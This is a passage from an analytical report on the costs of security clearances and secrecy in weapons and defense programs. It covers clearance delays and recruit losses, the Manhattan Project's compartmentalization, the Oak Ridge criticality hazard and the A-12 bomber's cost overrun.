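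The 243-day figure includes every case, so comparing it with most earlier figures does not show that waits have risen sharply. ClearanceJobs (2026) gave 227 days for defense contractors in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gave 205 days across the government for the same quarter, but both figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases. GAO has also found errors and gaps in the data that agencies report, including the Energy Department's, and some time at the start of the process that the official definition does not count. A recruit's real wait may therefore be longer than the published one.

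The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before vetting is complete. However, only about half of agencies supplied data, and the estimate includes ordinary federal jobs with no access to secrets. A new weapons designer who starts early still cannot see weapons designs. Some employers also leave recruits waiting. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes such a queue at the US cybersecurity agency, which was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

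Access to particular compartments can take longer. LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Some of that extra time seems to be avoidable paperwork. A Defense Department official told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot project had cut the time to admit contractors to compartmented intelligence by 60 to 80 percent, recovering about $100 million a year in lost working time. If the shorter process is as careful as the old one, the department had been paying that amount for no security benefit.

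### What a long wait does to accepted offers

A simple calculation shows how quickly a program can lose recruits while they wait for clearance. Suppose 100 people accept job offers but cannot start until they are cleared. If each has the same chance, *h*, of taking another job in any month, and nobody who leaves comes back, then 100 × (1 − *h*)ⁿ are still available after *n* months.

The waits in the table are the Energy Department's figures for 2023 and 2018 and the latest average for defense contractors. The monthly chances are assumptions, since nobody publishes real ones.

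| Wait for clearance | 2% leave each month | 5% leave each month | 10% leave each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 days (3.6 months) | 93 remain | 83 remain | 69 remain |
| 243 days (8 months) | 85 remain | 66 remain | 43 remain |
| 385 days (12.7 months) | 77 remain | 52 remain | 26 remain |

If each recruit has a 5 percent chance of dropping out in each month of an eight-month wait for clearance, an employer needs about 151 accepted offers for 100 people to start work. That is expensive but manageable if there are plenty of applicants.

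The effect on quality could be worse. Suppose instead that half of the 100 recruits are in great demand and have a 10 percent chance of leaving each month, while the other half have a 2 percent chance. After eight months, about 22 of the first group and 43 of the second remain, so the recruits in greatest demand make up a third of the pool instead of half. The employer can still fill every post by making more offers, much as Klaus Lackner predicted for Los Alamos in 1999.

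This example probably overstates the losses at a laboratory that puts recruits on the payroll at once and gives them useful unclassified work. Someone with a salary, a new home and interesting colleagues is less likely to drop out in month five than someone still waiting to start. The example may understate the losses in a field where competitors can make an offer within a week.

### Denials and withdrawals

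Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told NISPPAC that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end in a favorable decision. In the example above, where 66 recruits remain after eight months, a 2 percent denial rate would remove only about one more.

First-time applicants probably fail more often than that, because the 98 percent includes reinvestigations of people who have already passed once and are likely to pass again. People who expect a refusal may never apply, or may withdraw when the questions become difficult, and it is unclear how withdrawals are counted. Someone at the meeting asked whether DCSA would start publishing rejection rates for applicants, but the question was still open when the committee issued its minutes in June 2026.

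Officials also get some cases wrong. Before the Defense Department can deny a contractor's employee a clearance, it must give its grounds in a statement of reasons. Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 of these statements in a year and rejected 90, or about 9 percent, as factually or legally inaccurate. These rejections suggest that a system without legal review would turn away more suitable people.

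Secret programs can lose recruits who already have a clearance, even without a denial. ClearanceJobs reported that industry representatives complained to DCSA that an unresolved monitoring alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new contract or special access program, and that there is no deadline for resolving it. Secret programs often most want experienced cleared staff because they can start without an eight-month wait.

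### Who the rules have excluded

Even a low denial rate can mean a large loss if one of the people refused is exceptional. The best-known example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist Party membership in the 1930s, which he denied. Officials then kept him from leaving the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date, and let him go to China in 1955. He went on to lead China's missile development.

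The United States thus lost a leading engineer to a rival. China would surely have built missiles without Qian, since it had Soviet help and other foreign-trained engineers, but probably more slowly. One extreme case cannot show how often revoking a clearance backfires, but it does show that the harm from excluding someone depends on where that person goes next.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, lost his clearance in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, voted 4 to 1 against him a day before the clearance was due to expire. By then he was an occasional government adviser, not a working weapons designer at Los Alamos. The government lost the advice of someone who had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and other advisers could see what had happened to a prominent dissenter. Many scientists were angry, but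 that is weak evidence about recruiting, and the laboratory went on designing weapons. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision, citing a flawed process.

The Fort Monmouth case better shows how suspicion affects ordinary technical staff. The Army's Signal Corps ran radar and electronics laboratories at the New Jersey base. In 1953 and 1954, amid hearings held by Senator Joseph McCarthy, the Army suspended about 40 civilian employees there as possible security risks. None was convicted of spying, and the Army eventually reinstated nearly all of them, some only after years of appeals and lawsuits.

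The suspicion had some basis. Julius Rosenberg, who was executed for espionage in 1953, had worked for the Signal Corps in the early 1940s, as had two engineers from his spy ring who later fled to the Soviet bloc. But the ring's members had left long before the suspensions, and investigators looking for more spies mostly found people with left-wing relatives or old political associations. A laboratory in this position loses its suspended staff's work for years and also has to persuade new engineers to join.

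The bar on gay staff excluded a whole group without evidence against individuals. In 1953 President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" among the security reasons for refusing someone federal employment. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees. This argument was partly circular, because fear of dismissal was one of the main things a blackmailer could exploit. Frank Kameny, an astronomer with a Harvard doctorate, lost his job at the Army Map Service in 1957 under the government's policy against employing gay people and never worked for the government again.

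By the 1980s the rule often meant delay, because the Defense Department put gay applicants for industrial clearances through longer investigations. A group of Silicon Valley workers called High Tech Gays sued and won in 1987, but lost on appeal in 1990. In 1995 President Clinton banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in clearance decisions. The policy must have kept some engineers out of cleared work over those four decades, and the government later decided the rule was unnecessary.

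### Suspicion of scientists of Chinese origin

People can avoid sensitive work, even if no rule bars them, because they think investigators will treat them as suspects. The best recent evidence concerns universities, where researchers have no clearances and mostly publish their work. Weapons laboratory staff may react less strongly because they have accepted closer scrutiny, but an investigation has worse consequences for them.

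The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. Several of its cases were against academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or affiliations. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

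These are large shares, but an Asian American scholars' organization helped distribute the survey, and frightened people had more reason to answer it. The survey also measured thoughts of leaving rather than actual departures. Xie and colleagues partly addressed this by tracking the affiliations listed on scientific papers, which showed more scientists of Chinese descent moving from the United States to China in these years. Better salaries and laboratories in China, along with pandemic travel restrictions, could explain some of the increase.

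The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. Mervis (2023) reported in *Pall of suspicion*, an article in the journal Science, that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. The direct losses were small in a field with many thousands of researchers.

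*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia et al., 2024) used the 2010–2021 publications of more than 100,000 US life scientists to compare those who had worked with partners in China with those who had worked with partners in other countries. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with partners in China fell relative to that of the other group, and the gap was clearer when the analysis accounted for citations. The decline was steeper in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners.

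This design is much stronger than a survey because both groups had foreign partners and were compared over the same years. It still cannot fully separate the effect of fear of investigators from the effect of losing Chinese data, students and laboratory help. That loss would matter less to a secret program, whose staff could not share their main work with partners in China anyway. The fear might carry over, and the boycott after the Wen Ho Lee case suggests that it does.

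### Do the weapons laboratories run short of people?

GAO's 2024 audit covered seven weapons laboratories, plants and test sites with about 55,000 contractor employees. At the six that tracked staffing against a plan, employment was at least 93 percent of the planned level in every year of data from 2018 to 2022, and usually close to 100 percent. The seventh tracked hiring and exceeded its goal in 2022. Managers still had trouble finding some scientists, engineers and radiation control technicians, and officials at three sites said meeting the targets had taken considerable effort.

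Candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of job offers, and the NNSA considers a rate near 80 percent good. Those who refused cited pay and benefits, location, or a slow hiring process. The slow hiring could include the clearance wait, but GAO did not separate that wait from slow interviews and paperwork. The acceptance rate may also miss people who accept and then withdraw while waiting.

Few people leave once hired. Annual attrition, including retirements, was between 5.3 and 12.4 percent from 2018 to 2023 at the six sites with comparable figures. GAO did not name the sites, so it is unclear whether the research laboratories had higher attrition than the production plants. Attrition peaked in 2022, when many Americans were changing jobs. In 2023 it fell to between 5.3 and 8.2 percent, compared with 6.5 percent across the federal government.

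NNSA officials credited a special pay rise for lower attrition in 2023. The raise probably helped, but attrition also fell across the government that year. Turnover seems to have followed pay and the job market, as one would expect if the standing clearance rules had little effect on people already working there. Most people who strongly objected to those rules would have stayed away.

Clearance statistics also suggest that many recruits are still coming. According to figures presented to NISPPAC, initial Top Secret decisions for Energy Department contractors rose from 1,860 in the first three months of 2025 to 2,741 in the last three. Almost half of those 2,741 decisions came in December, so officials may have been clearing a backlog. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) puts contractor staff at about 59,000, but that figure covers eight sites and the earlier figure of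 55,000 covered seven, so comparing them does not show how much the workforce has grown.

These employers have attractions that offset the rules. The weapons laboratories own lasers, accelerators and pulsed-power machines that reproduce the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, and a physicist who wants to study matter under those conditions can do so in few other places. Many skills in the weapons complex are also hard to use elsewhere, which helps the laboratories keep staff. Some staff care about the mission, and others like the chance to do unclassified research, though GAO's figures don't measure how much either matters.

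The work is also steady. The NNSA has its largest workload since the Cold War, with a two-decade modernization effort costing about $200 billion, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a separate report from October 2026. This workload has not protected the agency's own federal employees, who oversee the contractors. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that staff cuts have exceeded the agency's recent hiring gains. Those cuts came from a decision to shrink the civil service, so they are weak evidence about the effect of clearances.

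The sites could probably find out how many recruits they lose to the clearance process. GAO found that the NNSA did not collect the contractors' exit surveys or data on how long certain jobs took to fill. Two years later, GAO found that the agency had still not fully assessed what its science workforce would need over the next two decades and had no plans to do so.

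## Does compartmentalization slow research?

A recruit who gets a clearance still sees only part of the program. Compartmentalization probably slows research most when nobody can predict who will need to know what, and much less when managers can give people well-defined tasks. The Manhattan Project had plenty of both kinds of work. The best-known estimate of the damage also comes from that project. It holds that compartmentalization delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months, but the reasoning behind that estimate is weak.

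### How divided knowledge costs time

Suppose one team discovers that an alloy cracks under radiation. If the other teams don't hear about it, one may repeat the test and another may build a part from the alloy. A third may suspect that somebody already has the answer and spend two weeks getting permission to ask.

A program with *n* teams has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between teams, so 12 teams have 66. Splitting them into three compartments of four leaves six links inside each compartment, or 18 in total.

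| How 12 teams are divided | Direct links left | Share of the original 66 |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 66 | 100% |
| Two compartments of six | 30 | 45% |
| Three compartments of four | 18 | 27% |
| Six compartments of two | 6 | 9% |

Most of the missing links would never have mattered. Suppose five of the 66 would have led to something useful. Managers who knew which five could often keep those links within compartments and lose little. Drawing three compartments at random would cut an average of three to four of the five.

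Real managers do better than chance at predicting who needs to talk to whom, because they know that people designing a pump must talk to people designing its motor. But research also depends on connections that nobody expects, and managers may be little better than chance at guessing those. Letting one person in each compartment talk to counterparts elsewhere helps only partly, because each question must then pass through people who may not see why it matters.

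### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, thought compartmentalization protected secrets and also made people more efficient, because they concentrated on their own work instead of satisfying their curiosity. He applied the need-to-know rule to everyone. He later called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history.

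Civilian officials compartmentalized uranium research in 1940, and the Army later extended the policy to almost everything. Its regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Officials divided the blueprints for production plants so that nobody could infer much about the whole, and told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Workers at the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the bomb, got a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

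Scientists at different sites needed formal agreements to exchange data. In June 1943, Groves negotiated one between Los Alamos, which was designing the bomb, and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was developing reactors to make plutonium. The agreement named the people at each laboratory who could exchange information, and it put production reactors, weapons and schedules off limits. For the most sensitive matters, J. Robert Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel from Los Alamos to Chicago. If scientists needed to share something an agreement did not cover, project leaders had to ask Groves or his district engineer.

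Some of the people running the project thought this went too far. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, had suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of the restrictions. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the June agreement might prove too strict. Within weeks of that agreement, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller were troubled by poor contact with the other sites. These complaints are better evidence than most postwar recollections, because they came from people who wanted the project to succeed and were describing problems as they arose. But none of the complaints included an estimate of the time lost.

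The policy also led at least one senior physicist, Edward Condon, to leave Los Alamos after about a month. He said that working under it was like attempting a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most of the staff had accepted the restrictions by early 1944. James Franck, a physicist at Chicago, conceded after the war that the Army had needed to be strict, but said that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

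British officials found that the Americans also used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them, and the two countries took many months to negotiate what they would share. Some of the delay that people blamed on security therefore came from bargaining between allies.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start American work on the bomb, gave the famous estimate to a Senate committee on December 10, 1945. Leviero described his argument in a New York Times report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard thought American scientists should have realized by the fall of 1940 that they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb. He argued that they didn't because the relevant facts were in different compartments. British scientists, who could talk to each other, worked it out and told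 the US government in mid-1941.

Szilard said that without this failure, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. The Associated Press quoted his best guess as "about the spring of 1944".

Szilard was therefore describing a mistake made under a civilian committee, before Groves arrived. His account is an argument against dividing up early research, but we can learn very little from it about the Army's rules at Oak Ridge or Los Alamos.

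Szilard's estimate of the delay is hard to defend. The gap between the fall of 1940 and the middle of 1941 is about nine months, half the delay he claimed. An American who made the calculation in 1940 would also have had to persuade a country still at peace to build enormous factories, and it is far from obvious that the government would have agreed.

Sluggishness added to the effects of secrecy. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's Uranium Committee, received the British findings in 1941 and locked them in his safe without showing them to the other members. Strict rules may have encouraged this, but a sensible need-to-know policy would not keep a committee from seeing the main evidence on its own subject.

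Britain is also a less clear-cut comparison than Szilard suggested, because it too kept capable people out of secret work and was lucky in what two of them did instead. British rules barred Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from Nazism, from secret radar research because they were enemy aliens. That was partly why they were free to work on the uranium bomb, and in early 1940 they made the key estimate that one would be small enough for an aircraft to carry.

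Szilard was not a neutral judge of how much harm secrecy had done, though that doesn't make his account false. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the Energy Department's technical information office, Groves kept him under investigation in 1943 even after security officials recommended ending the surveillance. When Szilard testified, senators were deciding how to control atomic energy after the war, and he wanted more freedom for scientists.

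Szilard also told the senators that American scientists could not discuss plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who went on to develop a better process. If so, the restriction caused duplicated work but also led to an improvement, perhaps because the Canadians had not seen the American design. On another occasion, Szilard said that compartmentalization failed because "significant matters gradually leak through anyway". That suggests the barriers delayed important information more often than they stopped it. A delay of some months in 1940 and 1941 seems plausible, but eighteen months seems too long.

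### Open discussion inside Los Alamos

Oppenheimer insisted that scientists inside Los Alamos be able to discuss the whole problem, and Groves gave way. New arrivals heard lectures, most of them by the physicist Robert Serber, on what the laboratory was trying to build. They could then attend a weekly colloquium. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley’s Interview (1965)*, Manley, one of Oppenheimer's main assistants, guessed that about 400 people came. He said somebody reported on progress for about an hour, and questions and ideas could take another hour.

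A meeting like this can replace missing links between people without taking much of their time. Four hundred people form 79,800 possible pairs, and no laboratory could arrange that many conversations, but one two-hour meeting a week gives each person a chance to notice that someone else's problem resembles their own. The colloquium also did not slow decisions, because Oppenheimer settled policy in smaller meetings, mostly with the heads of divisions.

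Groves disliked the colloquium but could tolerate it because Los Alamos was remote and fenced, and the Army censored its mail. In effect, he treated the whole laboratory as one compartment instead of dividing it into many. Soviet spies at Los Alamos also benefited from this openness.

The most striking evidence that sharing information helped comes from a small group of technically trained soldiers who ran the punched-card calculating machines at Los Alamos. At first, nobody told them what the numbers were for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the project to them. They had solved three problems in the nine months before the explanation, and they solved nine in the three months after it. Feynman said that they began working nights and inventing better methods.

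That is a ninefold increase in speed, but the explanation was not the only cause. Feynman took over the group at about the same time, and it learned to run several problems through the machines at once. His account is also a favorite story told decades later, so it may not be exact. Still, it is hard to improve a calculation without knowing what it is for, and the soldiers came up with some of the new methods themselves.

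British codebreakers made a similar trade after the war. According to siginthistorian (2022), a blog on the history of British signals intelligence, the intelligence agency GCHQ relied on vetting to operate with far fewer compartments than its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park. Access to its reports could remain tightly restricted outside the agency. Strict vetting and strict compartments are thus partly substitutes, and a program that trusts its vetting can let its researchers talk to one another.

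### The Navy's uranium

Thermal diffusion is a better-documented case of lost time than Szilard's. Philip Abelson, a physicist, began working on the method in 1940 and moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941. He put a uranium compound in the narrow gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter molecules, which contained uranium-235, tended to collect near the hot wall and rise, so the material at the top became slightly richer in that isotope.

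The Navy wanted uranium to power submarines, but President Roosevelt had ordered the Army to run the bomb project without the Navy. Naval research was therefore isolated from the Army's project and competed with it, according to the Naval Submarine League. Each side lacked information the other had. In January 1943, Ross Gunn, who led the Navy's effort, asked for data on reactor design, but Vannevar Bush, the government's head of wartime research, refused. Gunn did not know that the Chicago laboratory already had a working reactor.

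Oppenheimer did not learn how far Abelson's work had progressed until early 1944. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philip Abelson's Interview (2002)*, Abelson recalled being told to bring a summary of his work to the balcony of a Washington theater at eight one evening. There he met William Parsons, a naval officer working at Los Alamos, who took the news west. A short biography by the same museum says instead that Abelson informed Oppenheimer through a memo to Teller. Both accounts may be true, and neither describes an ordinary way of sharing results.

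Abelson's pipes could not easily make bomb-grade uranium, but Oppenheimer saw, as others had not, that they could make slightly enriched uranium to feed into the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which would then produce more bomb-grade uranium. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in late April 1944. Groves, whom OSTI describes as not up to date on the Navy's work, approved a full-scale plant in June. Its first section started up in September, and the whole plant was running by March 1945.

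The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the plant, despite its late start, made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available about a week sooner. Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how much more time an earlier start would have saved. Groves wrote only that an earlier and bigger plant would have had an "appreciable" effect on production in June and July 1945.

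The plant raised the share of uranium-235 in the feed from 0.71 percent to about 0.89 percent, an increase of a quarter. If the electromagnetic plant's output rose in proportion, each month of enriched feed saved about a week, and six more months would have saved roughly six weeks. The true saving is probably lower, because the electromagnetic plant was still starting up for much of 1944.

Compartmentalization was only partly to blame for this. Groves had visited Abelson's laboratory twice in 1942. In January 1943, several of the Army project's leading scientists inspected the pilot plant and calculated that a version making bomb-grade uranium would need 21,800 pipes and take 600 days to reach full enrichment. One of them, Eger Murphree, suggested using the method only for the early stages of enrichment, but their committee decided against it. Groves testified in 1954 that he agreed with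 Oppenheimer, who had called the oversight "a terrible scientific blunder".

So the people in charge knew about the method but judged it by the wrong standard. Rivalry between the services made them less likely to reconsider it, and secrecy kept it from Oppenheimer, who saw its value once he had the reports. In terms of the earlier example, the barrier cut one of many links, and that link happened to be valuable.

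### Measured evidence from patents and Soviet archives

Two bodies of research on secrecy use much larger samples than these wartime stories, though both are some distance from a single laboratory.

Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied wartime patents in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad, and put the American application on hold. Officials lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended.

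Gross compared the technical fields where firms had received secrecy orders with other fields. Affected firms shifted their patenting away from those fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also reduced later invention that built on the hidden work and made it harder to bring the inventions to market. The orders do seem to have kept the technology out of public view, so they at least partly achieved what the government wanted.

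This is the strongest statistical evidence that secrecy slows invention, since it covers thousands of cases and has a comparison group. Its main weakness is that officials chose to hide inventions with military uses, and demand for some of these would have fallen after 1945 anyway. Patent records also miss any follow-up work that stayed classified.

The study mostly measures what happens when outsiders cannot see an invention and its owner cannot profit from it. A company that cannot sell its radar component has a financial reason to leave the field, which a salaried physicist at Los Alamos does not have. The finding about follow-up invention applies better to compartmentalized laboratories, because researchers cannot build on a result they don't know about, whether it is hidden in another company or in the next building. Inside a laboratory, however, managers can still pass the result on.

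In *Secret Leviathan* (2023), Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, uses Soviet archives to study how secrecy affected government. He argues that secrecy let Soviet leaders act without public scrutiny, but slowed the administration and left the leaders themselves badly informed. He compares the burden to a tax on every piece of government business. In records from the Lithuanian branch of the KGB, the Soviet security police, roughly a third of the paperwork was about handling secret documents. The registers of secret papers were also secret, so officials had to track those too.

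Harrison also describes a breakdown in the Soviet labor camps in 1949. Camp locations were a state secret, and officials had become afraid to reveal them after the government toughened the penalties. But camps had to give suppliers and banks an address to do business with them. Camp administrators spent months looking for a legal way to do this and did not find one.

Harrison's figures measure paperwork rather than research, and they come from a security police office, which is an extreme case. Soviet officials could also be sent to a labor camp for a mistake that would earn an American a reprimand. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how much time a physicist loses to secrecy rules. They are more useful as a warning about the time staff spend logging documents and asking for approval. That time rarely appears in a budget, and it grows when people are afraid, because refusing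 a request is safer than approving it.

### When compartments help

Groves's defenders think the scientists' complaints give a distorted picture of the project. Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argued that Groves understood that the scientists' work was crucial but was only one of many critical parts of the project. The spending supports this view. The factories at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington State, took more than four fifths of the project's money, while Los Alamos took about 4 percent. Compartmentalization could have frustrated physicists and still been reasonable for the tens of thousands of people who built and ran the factories.

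Some technical work also went well when people knew almost nothing about its purpose. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves’s Interview*, Groves recalled that the bomb's detonators were not reliable enough, so the project gave the problem to the ordinary explosives department of the chemical company DuPont. By his account, DuPont's improved detonators cut the chance of the bomb failing for this reason from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30,000. The engineers could do this work without knowing about plutonium, as long as they knew what a detonator had to do.

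Ignorance may even have helped the operators of the electromagnetic plant, many of them young local women who did not know what the machines produced. Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, remembered a contest in which they outproduced a team of scientists. He thought the scientists lost because they stopped to investigate every small flicker of the dials. Knowing more helped the soldiers at the calculating machines, probably because they had a procedure to improve, while the operators had a fixed one to follow. Ignorance was dangerous elsewhere at Oak Ridge, where some workers handled uranium without knowing that it could start a chain reaction.

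Communication also takes time. If each of 12 teams held a one-hour meeting with every other team each week, each team would spend 11 hours a week in meetings. If a team met only with the others in a compartment of four, it would spend three. Abelson had almost no contact with the people at the Oak Ridge plants. He told his interviewer that this suited him because he knew what he wanted to do and had no time for chitchat. Small, closed teams at Lockheed's Skunk Works, which built secret aircraft, also had a reputation for speed.

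Much of what Groves valued, though, came from firm decisions and had little to do with secrecy. When he first visited Chicago, scientists were working on four or five ways to cool a reactor. Within about an hour he cut these to two, with helium as the favorite. Helium was the wrong choice, but DuPont's engineers later found the problems and went back to water. Groves could have made the same decision in front of the whole laboratory. Oppenheimer did something close to that at Los Alamos, where a few division leaders set priorities and hundreds of people heard each week how the work was going.

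## Does secrecy hide technical errors?

Secrecy probably helps technical errors survive, mostly because compartments keep what one group knows from another group that needs it. But in some of the best-documented cases, managers also ignored warnings they had received, and similar errors have lasted for years in fields without secrecy.

### How an error could survive

Fewer people can check a secret design for errors. Suppose each competent reader has a 10 percent chance of spotting a certain flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all of them miss it is 59 percent with five readers (0.9⁵) and 4 percent with thirty. Few secret programs can show a design to thirty people who did not help produce it.

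Extra reviewers help less if they all think alike. The managers of a secret program usually choose its reviewers, often from people who have worked on it. If everyone in the program shares a mistaken assumption, thirty insiders may be no more likely to notice it than five.

Workers may not recognize a hazard they are handling. A chemist may know how a plant stores its uranium, while only a physicist in another compartment knows how much of it is dangerous to keep together.

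Compartments can also keep bad news from people who would act on it. Auditors may have no access, and the people with access may want to protect the program. Fear of punishment makes this worse, as it did when Los Alamos staff stopped reporting lapses under "zero tolerance". Asking for a second opinion can also be risky. A safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak said he had only sent a document to outsiders for comment.

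### The uranium at Oak Ridge

By 1944, the Oak Ridge plants were preparing to handle growing amounts of enriched uranium, and most of the staff did not know what the uranium was for. William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in 1943, worked under threat of imprisonment with uranium code-named "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

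When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If enough uranium is close together, the chain reaction sustains itself, and the material is "critical". By modern figures, a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water, because water slows the neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily. A vat that goes critical releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, though it does not explode like a bomb.

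The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and was confident that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much purified material. According to Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below*, it did not know how water affected the amount needed. The physicists at Los Alamos knew, but they had not seen how the plant stored its uranium.

Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, discovered the danger by chance. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 content wrong, and he insisted on going there to fix them. The Army objected, citing its policy of keeping Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and they said they did.

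Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation was worse than Segrè had thought, because Segrè had noticed stacks of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Workers could fix the problems fairly easily by spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the uranium solutions.

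A colonel wanted Feynman to tell the staff the rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up their own groups to do the calculations and started redesigning the plant.

The National Park Service confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that he helped engineers work out how to store material without causing an accidental chain reaction. The more dramatic details, including his claim that the plant would otherwise have blown up, come from his own recollections decades later.

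If his account is broadly right, secrecy was the main cause of this error. The missing physics was basic knowledge at Los Alamos, and nobody seems to have been hiding bad news. The Army also contributed by relying on an estimate that no physicist had checked against the plant, and wartime haste may have contributed too. Even after the hazard was known, an accident occurred at Oak Ridge in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution collected in a drum and went critical, exposing eight workers to radiation.

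### The A-12

The A-12 Avenger II was a stealth bomber that the US Navy planned to fly from aircraft carriers. It was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it for no more than $4.777 billion and to fly it by June 1990. They would have to pay any costs above that ceiling.

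A small Pentagon office routinely checked cost data on large contracts and often spotted trouble before the military services reported it. Abba (2026), who was a senior analyst there, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the office could not check the A-12 because the program was too highly classified. The office got access on March 26, 1990, during a wider review of military aircraft. One of Abba's colleagues saw the figures that day and promptly told the head of the office, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. By March 28, the analysts had estimated that the A-12 would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling and was at least a year late.

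The analysts had used their ordinary methods on data the contractors already held. With earlier access, the analysts could probably have given the warning sooner.

The warning had no effect for two months. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard it on April 4 but accepted assurances from the Navy and the contractors. General Dynamics admitted to a possible overrun of $100 million to $300 million, while McDonnell Douglas admitted to none. On April 26, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the program would continue. On May 31, the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

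The Navy terminated the A-12 contract in January 1991. By then, it expected development to cost $7.5 billion and the first flight to take place in September 1992, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991).

Secrecy delayed the warning and made it easier to dismiss. Betti later explained that he thought Christle was "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the program only because it had excluded his office.

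Some of that secrecy may have been unnecessary. According to the Congressional Research Service (1989), Congress had already declared that the Pentagon could disclose unclassified data on the A-12 and two other secret weapons without harming national security, and had required regular reports on them.

Other people had access but still did not stop the program. Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. Pentagon budget staff had raised the possibility of overruns in August 1989, seven months before Christle's office saw the data, but the aircraft review did not use their work. Government auditors at both contractors' plants skipped required checks. Abba writes that the contractors' cost-control systems were excellent and that analysts had read the trends correctly.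 One admiral held back the bad figures so they would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy among the causes of the program's failure, alongside overly optimistic contractors and officials reluctant to challenge their superiors. The C-17 transport plane helps show how much the other causes mattered. McDonnell Douglas developed it at the same time as the A-12, also under a fixed-price contract, and the same 1990 review covered both. The C-17 program was not secret, but it also ended up more than $1 billion over its ceiling. In 1993 the defense secretary dismissed the general who had managed it, after investigators accused officials of improperly helping the company through a cash shortage.

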